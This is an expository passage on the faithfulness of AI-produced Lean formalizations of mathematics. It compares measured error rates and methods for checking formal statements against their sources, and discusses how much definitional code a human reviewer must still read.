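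The 42 percent is probably somewhat too high. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the OpenMath verdicts and agreed with all 10 favourable ones but only 8 of the 10 unfavourable ones. If the same proportion held for the whole library, about 34 percent of its statements would be divergent, although 10 cases are too few for a good estimate.

Meek and colleagues also used a second method, in which one model translated the Lean code back into English and another compared the result with the source. It gave similar totals of 40, 26 and 19 percent. The similar totals are weaker support than they seem, because the two methods agreed on only 73 to 78 percent of items. For RepoProver they agreed on 78 percent, but two judges who each marked about 18 percent of the items at random would agree on about 70 percent. The methods may be right about how many statements are wrong and still disagree about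 which ones.

The figure for M2F needs a different caution. For 1,834 of the 1,864 items, Meek and colleagues compared the Lean code with the English descriptions that M2F had written beside it, not with the source textbooks. A divergence could therefore mean that the description is wrong and the code is right, and the audit would miss any error that appears in both. Wang and colleagues, who developed M2F, had a human expert compare the theorem statements used in their proof tests with the textbooks, and the expert found nothing to correct. The two results don't contradict each other, but neither is an independent check of the whole library against the textbooks.

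Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath did worst because Mathlib covers so little of its subject. This explanation fits the difficulty agents have with missing definitions, but the three libraries also differ in their source books and in the systems that wrote them, so the comparison can't show that Mathlib's coverage is the cause.

### How often do people get it wrong?

People make many of the same mistakes. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 ProofNet entries, almost a third of the benchmark. *ReForm* (2025), which presents a translation model, reports errors of meaning in 38.5 percent of ProofNet's human-written statements and 16.4 percent of miniF2F's. The GPT-5.2 agent's estimated error rate of 30 percent on textbook mathematics is thus close to that of the people who wrote ProofNet.

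Careful review reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes the Annals Challenge, a set of the main theorems from 50 recent papers, which mathematicians translated into Lean by hand over ten months. The team reviewed every statement in depth and asked the papers' authors when the meaning was unclear. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of the 50, or 22 percent. In 7 other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

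The team corrected all of these before releasing the statements, and nobody has reported another mistake since. Most of the 50 were among the easier ones to state, since 36 needed only definitions already in Mathlib. AI systems still found errors in about one in five of these statements that the experts who translated and reviewed them had missed.

Browning and colleagues also report that by October 2, 2026, the collection of open problems described in *Formal Conjectures* contained 3,604 statements and had received 511 corrections of mistranslations. The share of statements that were mistranslated could be lower than 511 out of 3,604, or 14 percent, because some statements may have needed more than one correction. It could also be higher, because others may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

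With Dai and colleagues' retry method, only two of the original errors of meaning remained, and both were due to mistakes in the reference translations. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer, but the reference adds up n copies of 1/(n + 2), so DeepSeek's correct translation was marked wrong.

Faulty source statements also affect the scores. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the 18 faulty statements in their set, the share of statements for which Astra's translation compiled but failed the judge fell from 11.0 to 7.2 percent. A similar correction made little difference for the GPT-5.2 agent, because most of its rejected translations contained real errors.

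### Why the rates cannot share a table

These rates are not directly comparable because they are fractions of different totals. For example, the agent's 54 confirmed errors are 24 percent of the 227 statements, 27 percent of the translations that compiled, and 81 percent of the translations that the judges rejected.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. According to *ReForm*, about one in six miniF2F statements is wrong. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the English and the Lean in more than half the problems. They also counted formal versions that make a problem easier, for example by giving away the answer contestants must find, because they wanted to know whether a system could earn credit at a real olympiad. Only 16 of the 488 problems were impossible to prove as stated. Meek and colleagues, by contrast,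 accept a Lean statement stronger than its source, which a stricter judge might reject.

The scores of one translator, Herald, show how much the method matters. The first four are from Ospanov and colleagues, who used the test half of miniF2F, and the last is from Zhang and colleagues.

| Source text | Attempts per statement | Who decided | Herald's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 128 | LLM judge | 97.5% |
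| Competition problems | 128 | people | 62.7% |
| Competition problems | 1 | people | 55.3% |
| Competition problems | 1 | LLM judge | 49.6% |
| University textbooks | 1 | two LLM judges | 10.1% |

The LLM judge was slightly stricter than the people with one attempt but far more lenient with 128. This is probably because one acceptance is enough, so a judge that occasionally accepts a bad translation has 128 chances to do so. The difference isn't always this large. People accepted 86.1 percent of *ReForm*'s own translations of miniF2F, and an LLM judge accepted 87.7 percent.

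Even two automatic judges can give different results for the same translations. Besides Opus, Dai and colleagues used GTED, a program that compares the structure of two formulas. Retries raised the share of exercises judged correct from 51.1 to 70.4 percent with Opus as the judge, but the share stayed at 44.1 percent with GTED. GTED often gave lower scores to translations that Opus rated equivalent to the reference but that had a different form, and the retries produced more of these.

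Combining rates from different papers can be as misleading as comparing them. Before the work of Ospanov and colleagues, the best reported scores on miniF2F were 97 percent for translation and 69 percent for proof. Multiplying them gives an estimate of about 67 percent for a system that does both. When Ospanov and colleagues connected the translators to the provers and compared the proved theorems with the original problems, the best combination solved about 36 percent. The translators were less accurate than their LLM judges had indicated, and part of the provers' score came from formal statements that were easier than the original problems.

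## How can a formal statement be checked against its source?

Lean can compare two formal statements, but it can't compare a formal statement with an English one, so there are two ways to check a translation. A person or a language model can read both versions, but may misjudge whether they match. Alternatively, a program can compare the translation with a second formal statement, which is more exact, but the second statement may itself be wrong.

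### Asking a language model

The simplest method is to give an LLM judge the source and the Lean code and ask whether they make the same claim. Meek and colleagues instead asked the judge whether each implies the other.

The judge also needs the project's own definitions, because the meaning of a theorem may depend on them. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 197 statements from 18 Lean projects and includes these definitions with each one. One theorem concerns sums of random steps, where each step must average zero given the earlier events. An early version also required the earlier events to determine the step completely. A step that is fixed in advance and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only sums in which every step is zero. A judge could find this mistake only by reading the definitions the theorem uses.

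The best judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7 percent of the 197 statements correctly, compared with the 56 percent it would have scored by calling every statement incorrect. But GPT-6 Astra drafted the answer key, and a person reviewed only the cases Astra was unsure about. If Sol makes the same mistake as Astra in a case nobody reviewed, Sol's answer is scored as correct.

Other studies found very different accuracy. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) used a model to find Mathlib counterparts for passages in the Stacks Project. The researchers examined 108 of the matches it labeled exact and confirmed 103, but they considered the model's overall accuracy too low to use without human checks. People had already reviewed Mathlib's statements, so the test probably included few subtle mistranslations.

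*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents' translations of postgraduate and research-level theorems. Two experts found only about 18 percent of the translations that compiled to be faithful. A panel of Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, with three votes each, agreed with the experts 78.5 percent of the time. Rejecting every translation would have matched the experts about 82 percent of the time. The panel recognized only 9 percent of the faithful translations.

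Asking the same model to judge a translation repeatedly helps little. The blog post *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful* reports a test in which a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged each translation of a ProofNet exercise 31 times. The model gave the same answer all 31 times for 88 percent of the translations, so a majority vote rarely changed the result. Of the translations it accepted, 76 percent were faithful.

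A judge is also less reliable inside a repair loop. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), one agent writes a statement, a second checks its meaning and a third repairs it, until the checker accepts it. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong version 10 percent of the time and its verdicts are independent. If it is given five wrong versions, it has a 41 percent chance of accepting at least one. Good feedback should improve later versions, but the loop stops at the first version the checker accepts, even if that version is wrong.

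### Translating back into English

In back-translation, the model that translates the Lean code into English must not have access to the source. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean can then help check the formal statement by comparing the two English texts.

Back-translation works only if the English describes the code as written. A model may translate a predicate called `IsKnotted` as "knotted" even though it is defined as `True`. It may also recognize a famous theorem and give the usual wording instead of describing the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen object in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that someone must then check whether the back-translation is faithful to the code, which is the original problem in the other direction.

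In an experiment by Mohammad and Sheikh, back-translation caught 58.9 percent of altered statements while wrongly flagging 3 percent of faithful ones. An LLM judge caught 63.3 percent at the same rate of false alarms.

### The round trip

A round trip goes one step further and translates the English back into formal language, so that a program can make the comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code:

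1. A language model translates the rule into logical formulas, using a fixed vocabulary for that code.
2. The model translates the formulas back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates this English into formulas again.
4. A solver, Z3, checks whether the first and second sets of formulas are logically equivalent.

If they differ, a model reads all four texts and identifies the first step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, repeats the later ones and tests again, up to three times.

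| Rules | Translator | Passed at first | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | (the same) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 91% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% | (the same) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% | 95% |

These percentages measure agreement between two formal versions, not faithfulness to the law. If the first translation leaves out the words "at night", the English version and the second translation will leave them out too, and the solver will find the two formal versions equivalent.

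One of the researchers graded 25 of Claude's translations without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a small mistake. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had small mistakes. The sample is so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The grading by Amrollahi and colleagues suggests that agreement isn't necessary for faithfulness, though they describe it as necessary but not sufficient. When a faithful translation fails, the meaning has changed in a later step.

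Repeating the process until two versions agree could also let through mistakes that both versions share. A check for this is the study's separate language model, which compared each original rule with its back-translation. It flagged 39 of the 258 rules that passed before repair as contradictory or unrelated, and 57 of the 378 that passed afterwards. Both come to 15 percent, so there is no sign that repair produced agreement at the expense of meaning, though the comparison model is unreliable on legal text.

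Repair failed most often when the vocabulary lacked a needed term or when the rule had nested conditions, exceptions, or a numerical limit that depended on something else.

### Proving two formal statements equivalent

Benchmarks often include a trusted formal version of each statement, which a program can compare with a new translation. The obvious test is to prove that each implies the other, but Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that this accepts far too much. The test counts "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" as equivalent, because both are provable in Mathlib. To show that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove the second. The test gets worse as provers improve, because they can do this for more pairs.

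Two earlier tests, BEq and BEq+, restrict the tactics a prover can use to derive one statement from the other. In some cases they also check that the proof text mentions the assumed statement, but a proof can mention an assumption without needing it.

SemantEq instead limits what a proof may do. One statement must turn into the other through four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, for example by swapping the two sides of an "and"
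- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, such as the one that links `Nat.Prime` to the school definition of a prime
- adding a variable or filling one in
- weakening the statement in a simple way, for example by dropping one of its conclusions

The last two can lose information, so SemantEq requires a separate chain of steps in each direction. Its search program also reruns each proof without the assumption and rejects any that still work, since they did not need the assumption.

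Li and colleagues compared the tests on 1,303 pairs of ProofNet statements, of which 369 were equivalent. SemantEq's search accepted 242 equivalent pairs and no non-equivalent ones, while BEq+ accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent ones. The labels favour SemantEq somewhat, because the researchers changed 102 of them from "equivalent" to "not equivalent" and had reviewed 88 of those because their own programs could not confirm that the pairs were equivalent. With the original labels, SemantEq still accepted no non-equivalent pairs, but it found only 51 percent of the equivalent pairs instead of 66 percent.

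GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote proofs. Under two prompts that did not limit its methods, it proved both directions for 43 of 104 non-equivalent pairs with one prompt and 45 with the other. SemantEq's auditing program rejected at least one direction for every such pair, and it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs under the best prompt.

A failed equivalence proof does not show that a translation is wrong. SemantEq's search rejected 1,061 of the 1,303 pairs, but 127 of the rejected pairs were equivalent. A search can miss an equivalence because it runs out of time, because the library lacks a fact that connects the two wordings, or because the connection needs a step that the rules forbid. Giving the search nearly nine times as much computing time led it to accept at most three more pairs. Showing that two statements differ requires positive evidence, such as a case in which one holds and the other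 fails.

Even an accepted proof doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct, because the translation may repeat a mistake in the reference. A theorem from a new paper usually has no reference.

### Testing consequences and counterexamples

Researchers can also check a formal statement by testing what follows from it. Han and colleagues break each reference theorem into simpler theorems, which they call shadows. For example, a theorem that a function is bounded and attains its maximum has one shadow for the boundedness and another for the maximum. Lean first confirms that the shadows together are equivalent to the reference. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply the translation. A translation that lacks a conclusion fails the first condition, and one that adds a conclusion fails the second.

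Han and colleagues report that this method agreed with experts on 98.8 percent of the agents' translations, compared with 80.6 percent for BEq+. It accepted no unfaithful translations and missed 7 percent of the faithful ones. A language model drafts the shadows and experts correct them, which takes about 10 minutes per problem. But someone has to write a correct reference first, and the researchers withdrew one problem because its reference was wrong.

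Mohammad and Sheikh's method in *The Faithfulness Gap* needs no reference. A language model reads the English and proposes test claims, called probes, some that should follow from the theorem and some that shouldn't. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and a prover has 30 seconds to settle each one. For example, one theorem says that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous, which roughly means that it can't become arbitrarily steep. A translation of this theorem left out "closed". A probe refuted it with the function 1/x on the interval from 0 to 1, without its endpoints, because 1/x gets steeper without limit near 0.

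The reported result is that the method caught 89.6 percent of altered statements with 3 percent false alarms. The test set makes this look stronger than it is. The researchers created the altered statements with fixed rules, such as swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis. The method creates its probes by altering the source in the same four ways and asking a model for claims that separate the two versions. It was therefore looking for the kinds of mistakes that the researchers had put in. (FormalRx's error detector also did much worse on natural errors than on artificial ones.)

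A separate set of 384 translations written by a language model is a better test. Two experts labelled the translations, and Mohammad and Sheikh measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.77 against the experts, LLM judges scored 0.58, and the two experts scored 0.81 against each other. This is encouraging, but Mohammad and Sheikh don't report what share of the errors in these translations their method detected. The main set's stated size is 2,183 pairs, but its breakdown adds up to 2,132, and Qiu and colleagues list the data as not public.

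A deeper problem is that Mohammad and Sheikh's definition counts any true theorem in the library as a faithful translation of any other, because it only requires a translation to be provably equivalent to a correct version. The time limit may hide this problem in practice, but a stronger prover would prove more of the probes directly, without using the translation. The shadow tests are less vulnerable to this because most of their proofs are fixed in advance.

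### Asking the author

Sometimes a statement is ambiguous and only its author can settle what it means. In *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system for formalizing one's own papers, an agent first reads each statement in ordinary language and checks whether it has exactly one sensible reading. If the context makes the meaning clear, the agent records its reading as an explicit assumption, which the author can change. If not, it stops and asks the author, using words and formulas instead of Lean. It also asks before any repair that would substantially change a main result.

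The developers tried the system on three of their own papers. In one, on the effects of a treatment under extreme conditions, the agent recorded 94 readings. While it was writing the Lean statements, four more points came up that only the authors could settle, including whether a constant in an assumption may depend on the sample size. Five of the paper's seven results were false as printed, and the authors accepted a weaker version of each. All seven now have complete Lean proofs.

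Asking the author works only when the agent notices there is something to ask. For many older papers, the author is not available. The 94 recorded readings let the author check for wrong guesses, but they are a lot to review, and the developers don't report how many were wrong. The system also has an automatic mode that follows its own recommendations, but the developers suggest this mode only for a first pass.

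### One wrong statement under each method

In Version A, the faithful translation of the extreme value theorem given earlier, f attains its maximum on the compact set K. Version C requires only that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). The verdicts below are inferred from how the methods work, not from experiments.

| Method | Does it catch version C? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | probably | The order of "for every" and "there is" is visible, but the judge may overlook it. |
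| Back-translation | if it is literal | "For every y there is an x" clearly differs from "attains its maximum". |
| Round trip | not if it is literal | The literal English leads straight back to version C. |
| Plain two-way proof against version A | no | Mathlib can prove both versions, so each "implies" the other. |
| SemantEq against version A | it should | Getting from C to A requires a proof about compactness, not a rewording. |
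| Counterexample | yes, with the right one | On the open interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x has no maximum, but the conclusion of C still holds. |
| Asking the author | only if the author sees C in words | The English has one clear meaning, so the system has no reason to ask. |

If a back-translator carelessly writes "f attains its maximum", someone comparing the two English texts would miss the mistake. In a round trip, the second translation would turn that sentence into version A, and a strict comparison of A with C would reveal the mistake.

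### When the checker shares the translator's blind spots

Most of these methods use a language model at some step. Suppose a translator makes 100 mistakes and each of two judges misses 10 of them. If the misses are independent, about one mistake gets past both judges. If both judges miss the same 10, the second judge catches no additional mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to miss mostly the same mistakes, especially if that model also wrote the translation.

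Meta's ATLAS project relied mainly on AI systems to check whether its Lean versions of 26 textbooks were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users who looked at the results found serious mistakes. The project reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any formalized statement there without a fatal error. These comments concern individual books and are not an audit of the whole library.

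A common precaution is to use a different family of models for checking. In PaperFormalizer, GPT-6.1 Sol writes most of the Lean, and Claude Opus plans the work and acts as a second reviewer of the proofs. In the round-trip study, GPT-5.2's results improved when Claude looked for the faulty step, but the improvement may have had little to do with GPT-5.2 checking its own work. GPT-5.2 had identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83 percent of traffic cases and 97 percent of wildlife cases, but it had been instructed to examine that step first and stop at the first problem. Without that instruction, the figures fell to 9 and 16 percent.

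Different model families can also make the same mistakes. Han and colleagues' panel had nine votes, three from each company's model, so it could reject a translation only if at least two models voted against it. It still rejected about nine in ten of the faithful translations. A different kind of check, such as testing a counterexample in Lean, is more likely to find what a judge missed.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

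Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, because doing so is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input.

Their argument uses a textbook author who picks a polynomial p with integer coefficients and writes three things:

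1. Let N be the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
2. Let r = 1/(N + 1).
3. Then obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The passage makes sense only if N exists. With the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so N does not exist and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator must then decline. But a Lean version that defines N with `sInf`, Mathlib's function for the least element of a set, still compiles. `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers, so r becomes 1.

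For other polynomials, nobody may be able to tell whether N exists. For any computer program, there is a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n, so N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. With a device that could answer every halting question, one could test the inputs one by one until finding such an input, but if there were none, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even with this device, no method can settle every case. They obtain harder and harder questions, without limit, by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is".

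They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", but this covers only problems at a finite level of their hierarchy of difficulty. The conclusion also assumes that the translator must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists.

The theorem rules out any translator, however capable, that handles every possible text, always answers and is never wrong. But it doesn't establish how often difficult passages occur. Similarly, no program can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement is provable, yet AI systems prove hard theorems. An author who writes "the least prime greater than n" has either shown that such a prime exists or can expect the reader to know that it does.

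The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may say "I don't know" or ask a question. Bastounis and colleagues write that a translator must admit to not knowing in many cases. A translator that always asked would never be wrong but would be useless, so its practical value depends on how often it has to ask.

Another option is to put the hidden assumption into the formal statement. Here `B m` stands for "the equation has no solution when n = m":

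```lean
theorem square_identity (B : ℕ → Prop) (N : ℕ)
    (hN : IsLeast {m | B m} N)           -- assumes that N exists
    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / (N + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

In this version, the identity holds if N is the least such number. The translator doesn't have to find out whether N exists, and a reader can see that the question is open. If N doesn't exist, the statement is vacuous, which Bastounis and colleagues would call a mistranslation, but it still avoids silently substituting 0.

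PaperFormalizer's questions to its authors were of a different kind. One was whether a constant may depend on the sample size. No computation could have determined what the authors meant, and they settled the question by stating their reading.

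## How much must a person still read?

A referee has to read the proof in an ordinary paper, but a person checking a formal proof reads only the statement and the definitions it depends on, because the kernel checks the rest. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports 29,500 intermediate theorems in its 13-million-line proof, and someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's theorem holds can skip all of them. How much reading this saves depends on how many definitions the statement relies on and whether anyone has already checked them.

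### Statements of a line or two

Two of the most famous statements in mathematics need very little beyond Mathlib:

```lean
-- Fermat's Last Theorem
∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

-- the Riemann hypothesis
∀ z : ℂ, z ≠ 1 → (∀ k : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → riemannZeta z = 0 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The first statement uses only natural numbers, powers and "not equal". The second means that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Lean supplies a default one. The condition `z ≠ 1` excludes that point so that the reader doesn't need to know the default.

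In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof Alpöge announced the following month. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own `riemannZeta`. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that this leaves little room for a rigged statement.

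Reading such lines is a skill, but Liehr and colleagues found it much quicker to learn than writing Lean proofs. They taught it with a game in which a language model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle error. Players had to identify the correct version and find the mistake in the other.

### Statements of thousands of lines

The Hodge conjecture also fits into one sentence of English: every Hodge class on a complex projective variety is a rational linear combination of the classes of subvarieties (Charles, 2008). A complex projective variety is the set of common zeros of some polynomials, and the classes belong to its cohomology, an algebraic record of its shape. In *The Hodge Conjecture*, Buzzard (2019) asked other Lean users how far they were from being able to state it. Sébastien Gouëzel answered "quite far", as they had smooth manifolds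 but no cohomology.

A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture now exists, as a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's collection of open problems. According to Xena, it relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which still lacks notions such as the map from subvarieties to their cohomology classes. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a repository with formal statements of seven famous problems, contains only an "axiomatic sketch" of the conjecture. Such a sketch is quicker to read because it assumes properties of the missing objects instead of constructing them, but a reader then has to judge whether the assumptions are right.

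Axiom's classification of finite simple groups is the largest case with a complete proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as primes are of whole numbers. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the theorem's list: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families of Lie type, and 26 exceptional groups called sporadic. The formal theorem is five lines long, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, the library that contains the definitions. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines determine what the theorem means.

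| Statement | To read beyond Mathlib | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 line | 13 million lines |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1 line | millions of lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 lines | none |

Even for the finite groups, there is much less to read. At 40 lines to a page, 5,600 lines make 140 pages, while the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. A specialist could read 140 pages in a few weeks, though Buzzard knows of nobody who has.

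### One wrong definition in a hundred

A long chain of definitions is risky even if each one is very likely to be right. If each of *n* definitions has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 definitions and an error rate of 1 percent, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

| Definitions | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
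|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

If the 5,600 lines beneath the finite-group theorem contained 280 definitions of 20 lines each, and each definition had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 94 percent. Being 95 percent sure that 100 definitions are all correct would require an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 definitions. No translator or reviewer discussed so far has demonstrated an error rate that low.

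Real errors aren't independent. A translator that misunderstands one convention may repeat the mistake in twenty definitions, so at the same average error rate, fewer projects will contain errors, but each of those will contain more. Some errors are harmless, such as a definition that is wrong only in a case the theorem never uses. But definitions build on one another, so a mistake in one can change the meaning of everything that depends on it. The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of the risk, but it explains why a reader can be confident about each definition and still have good reason to doubt the whole.

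### What OpenAI's October release contained

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Buzzard reports on Xena that about 45 percent came with some Lean code. He found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which is not the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes that the Lean code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

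OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published the collection before all the formalizations were complete. The danger is that readers will see that a paper comes with Lean code and assume that Lean has checked its main theorem.

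The published counts are hard to compare because they use different totals and dates. The October figures come from Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) and from Leech and colleagues, and the November figures come from Buzzard.

| Date | Count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | papers whose main result Lean had checked | 162 | 22% of papers |
| October 10 | problems with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of problems |
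| November 12 | papers with some Lean code | about 325 | 45% of papers |
| November 12 | theorems with Lean code | 290 | 40% of papers, if each has its own |
| November 12 | theorems whose code states the main result | about 252 | 35% of papers, if each has its own |

The two October counts agree well. If the 162 papers all concern different problems, they cover 44 percent of the 372. Buzzard's two figures don't match each other, since 45 percent of 722 is 325, not 290. Several papers may share one formalization, or the 45 percent may be a share of problems, like the October figures. The rise from 162 to about 252 is plausible because OpenAI had said it would add formalizations. By any of these counts, most of the papers had no Lean proof of their main result.

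For the remaining 252, someone still has to compare the statements in detail. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that people had still not done this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. An error rate of 1 percent would mean two or three wrong statements among the 252. The 22 percent rate that AI auditors found among the hand-written *Annals* statements would mean about 55.

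OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the formalized papers are less likely to contain errors, because the withdrawals share one cause and more than half of the collection had no Lean code.

### Is a successful proof evidence for its statement?

A good argument supports Buzzard's remark that Axiom's proof is the best evidence for its statement. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a misprint in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, made it describe some other group, the real Monster would still be a finite simple group but would no longer be on the list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. The same reasoning applies to each of the other 25 sporadic groups, provided its definition picks out one specific group,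 so the proof tests many definitions that nobody has read.

But the proof can succeed even if the list includes groups it shouldn't. If the definition of one infinite family included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. A less obvious mistake might let a family include one of the sporadic groups, and the proof could then succeed despite a misprint in that group's own definition. Axiom's proof follows the published one and is enormously long, so the statement is probably not trivial, but it could still be slightly weaker than intended.

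More generally, the effect of a wrong definition depends on where the theorem uses it:

| | Definition too narrow | Definition too wide |
|---|---|---|
| In a hypothesis | The theorem covers too few cases, and a proof may exist. | The theorem covers too many cases and is probably false. |
| In the conclusion | The theorem promises too much and is probably false. | The theorem promises too little, and a proof may exist. |

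The term "Hodge class", for instance, appears in the hypothesis of the Hodge conjecture. If a faulty definition allowed only the class 0, the conjecture would be trivially true, since 0 is a linear combination of anything.

How much a proof should reassure a reader also depends on how easy the unfaithful statements are to prove. Suppose that 10 of a system's 100 formal statements are unfaithful, and that 5 of these are false and 5 are true but too weak. If the system proves every true statement, it proves 95, of which 5 are unfaithful, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 5. But weak statements are usually easier to prove. If the system proves all 5 weak statements but only half of the 90 faithful ones, 5 of the 50 statements it proves are unfaithful. The error rate is still 10 percent, so in this case a proof is no evidence that a statement is faithful.

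Agents' errors tend to leave a statement provable, as with the missing parts and added hypotheses that Meek and colleagues found. Buzzard's remark therefore does not hold for formal theorems in general, though it is well founded for the classification of finite simple groups, where most mistakes in the sporadic definitions would make the theorem false. It also does not apply to a statement without a proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented an earlier Lean statement of the same classification. It used an axiom called `omitted` in place of every missing proof, so Lean could not have detected a misprint in one of the sporadic groups.

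### Ways to cut the reading

When experts have reviewed a library definition and many later theorems depend on it, a new reader can usually take it as given. That is why a person needs to read only one line to check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The coordinated effort that Avigad and colleagues call for would let people read each definition once instead of once per project.

But a library earns this trust only through review. The finite-group definitions are in Tau Ceti, where AI systems both write and review the code, according to the description of *TauCeti*. People control the roadmaps and can report problems. This may work well, but the calculation above about shared blind spots applies to it, and readers can't yet trust Tau Ceti's definitions as they do Mathlib's.

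A person who receives a million lines of Lean first has to find the statement being proved. Comparator puts this statement in a short challenge file, separate from the proof. A short settings file, documented in *Comparator*, names the theorems to compare. The Lean statement in the Lech paper is in a challenge file of this kind, so a reader can easily see that it is not the conjecture.

A person can also read a statement once and have many proofs checked against it. In *Lean Eval*, a benchmark built on comparator, people write each trusted statement once, and comparator checks every submission against it. But a challenge file doesn't shorten the definitions it imports. For the finite groups, it would contain the five-line theorem and import the other 5,600 lines.

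**Test lemmas.** Instead of reading a complicated definition, a person can read short theorems about it. Mathlib constructs `riemannZeta` in a roundabout way, through integrals of other functions, but it also proves these two facts:

```lean
theorem zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_cpow {s : ℂ} (hs : 1 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s

theorem differentiableAt_riemannZeta {s : ℂ} (hs' : s ≠ 1) :
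    DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s
```

The first is that when s has real part greater than 1, the function equals the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on. (Lean's sum starts at n = 0, but the extra term is 1/0, which Lean sets to 0.) The second is that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties. A reader who knows that theorem can be sure, without reading the definition of `riemannZeta`, that it is the right function everywhere except at 1.

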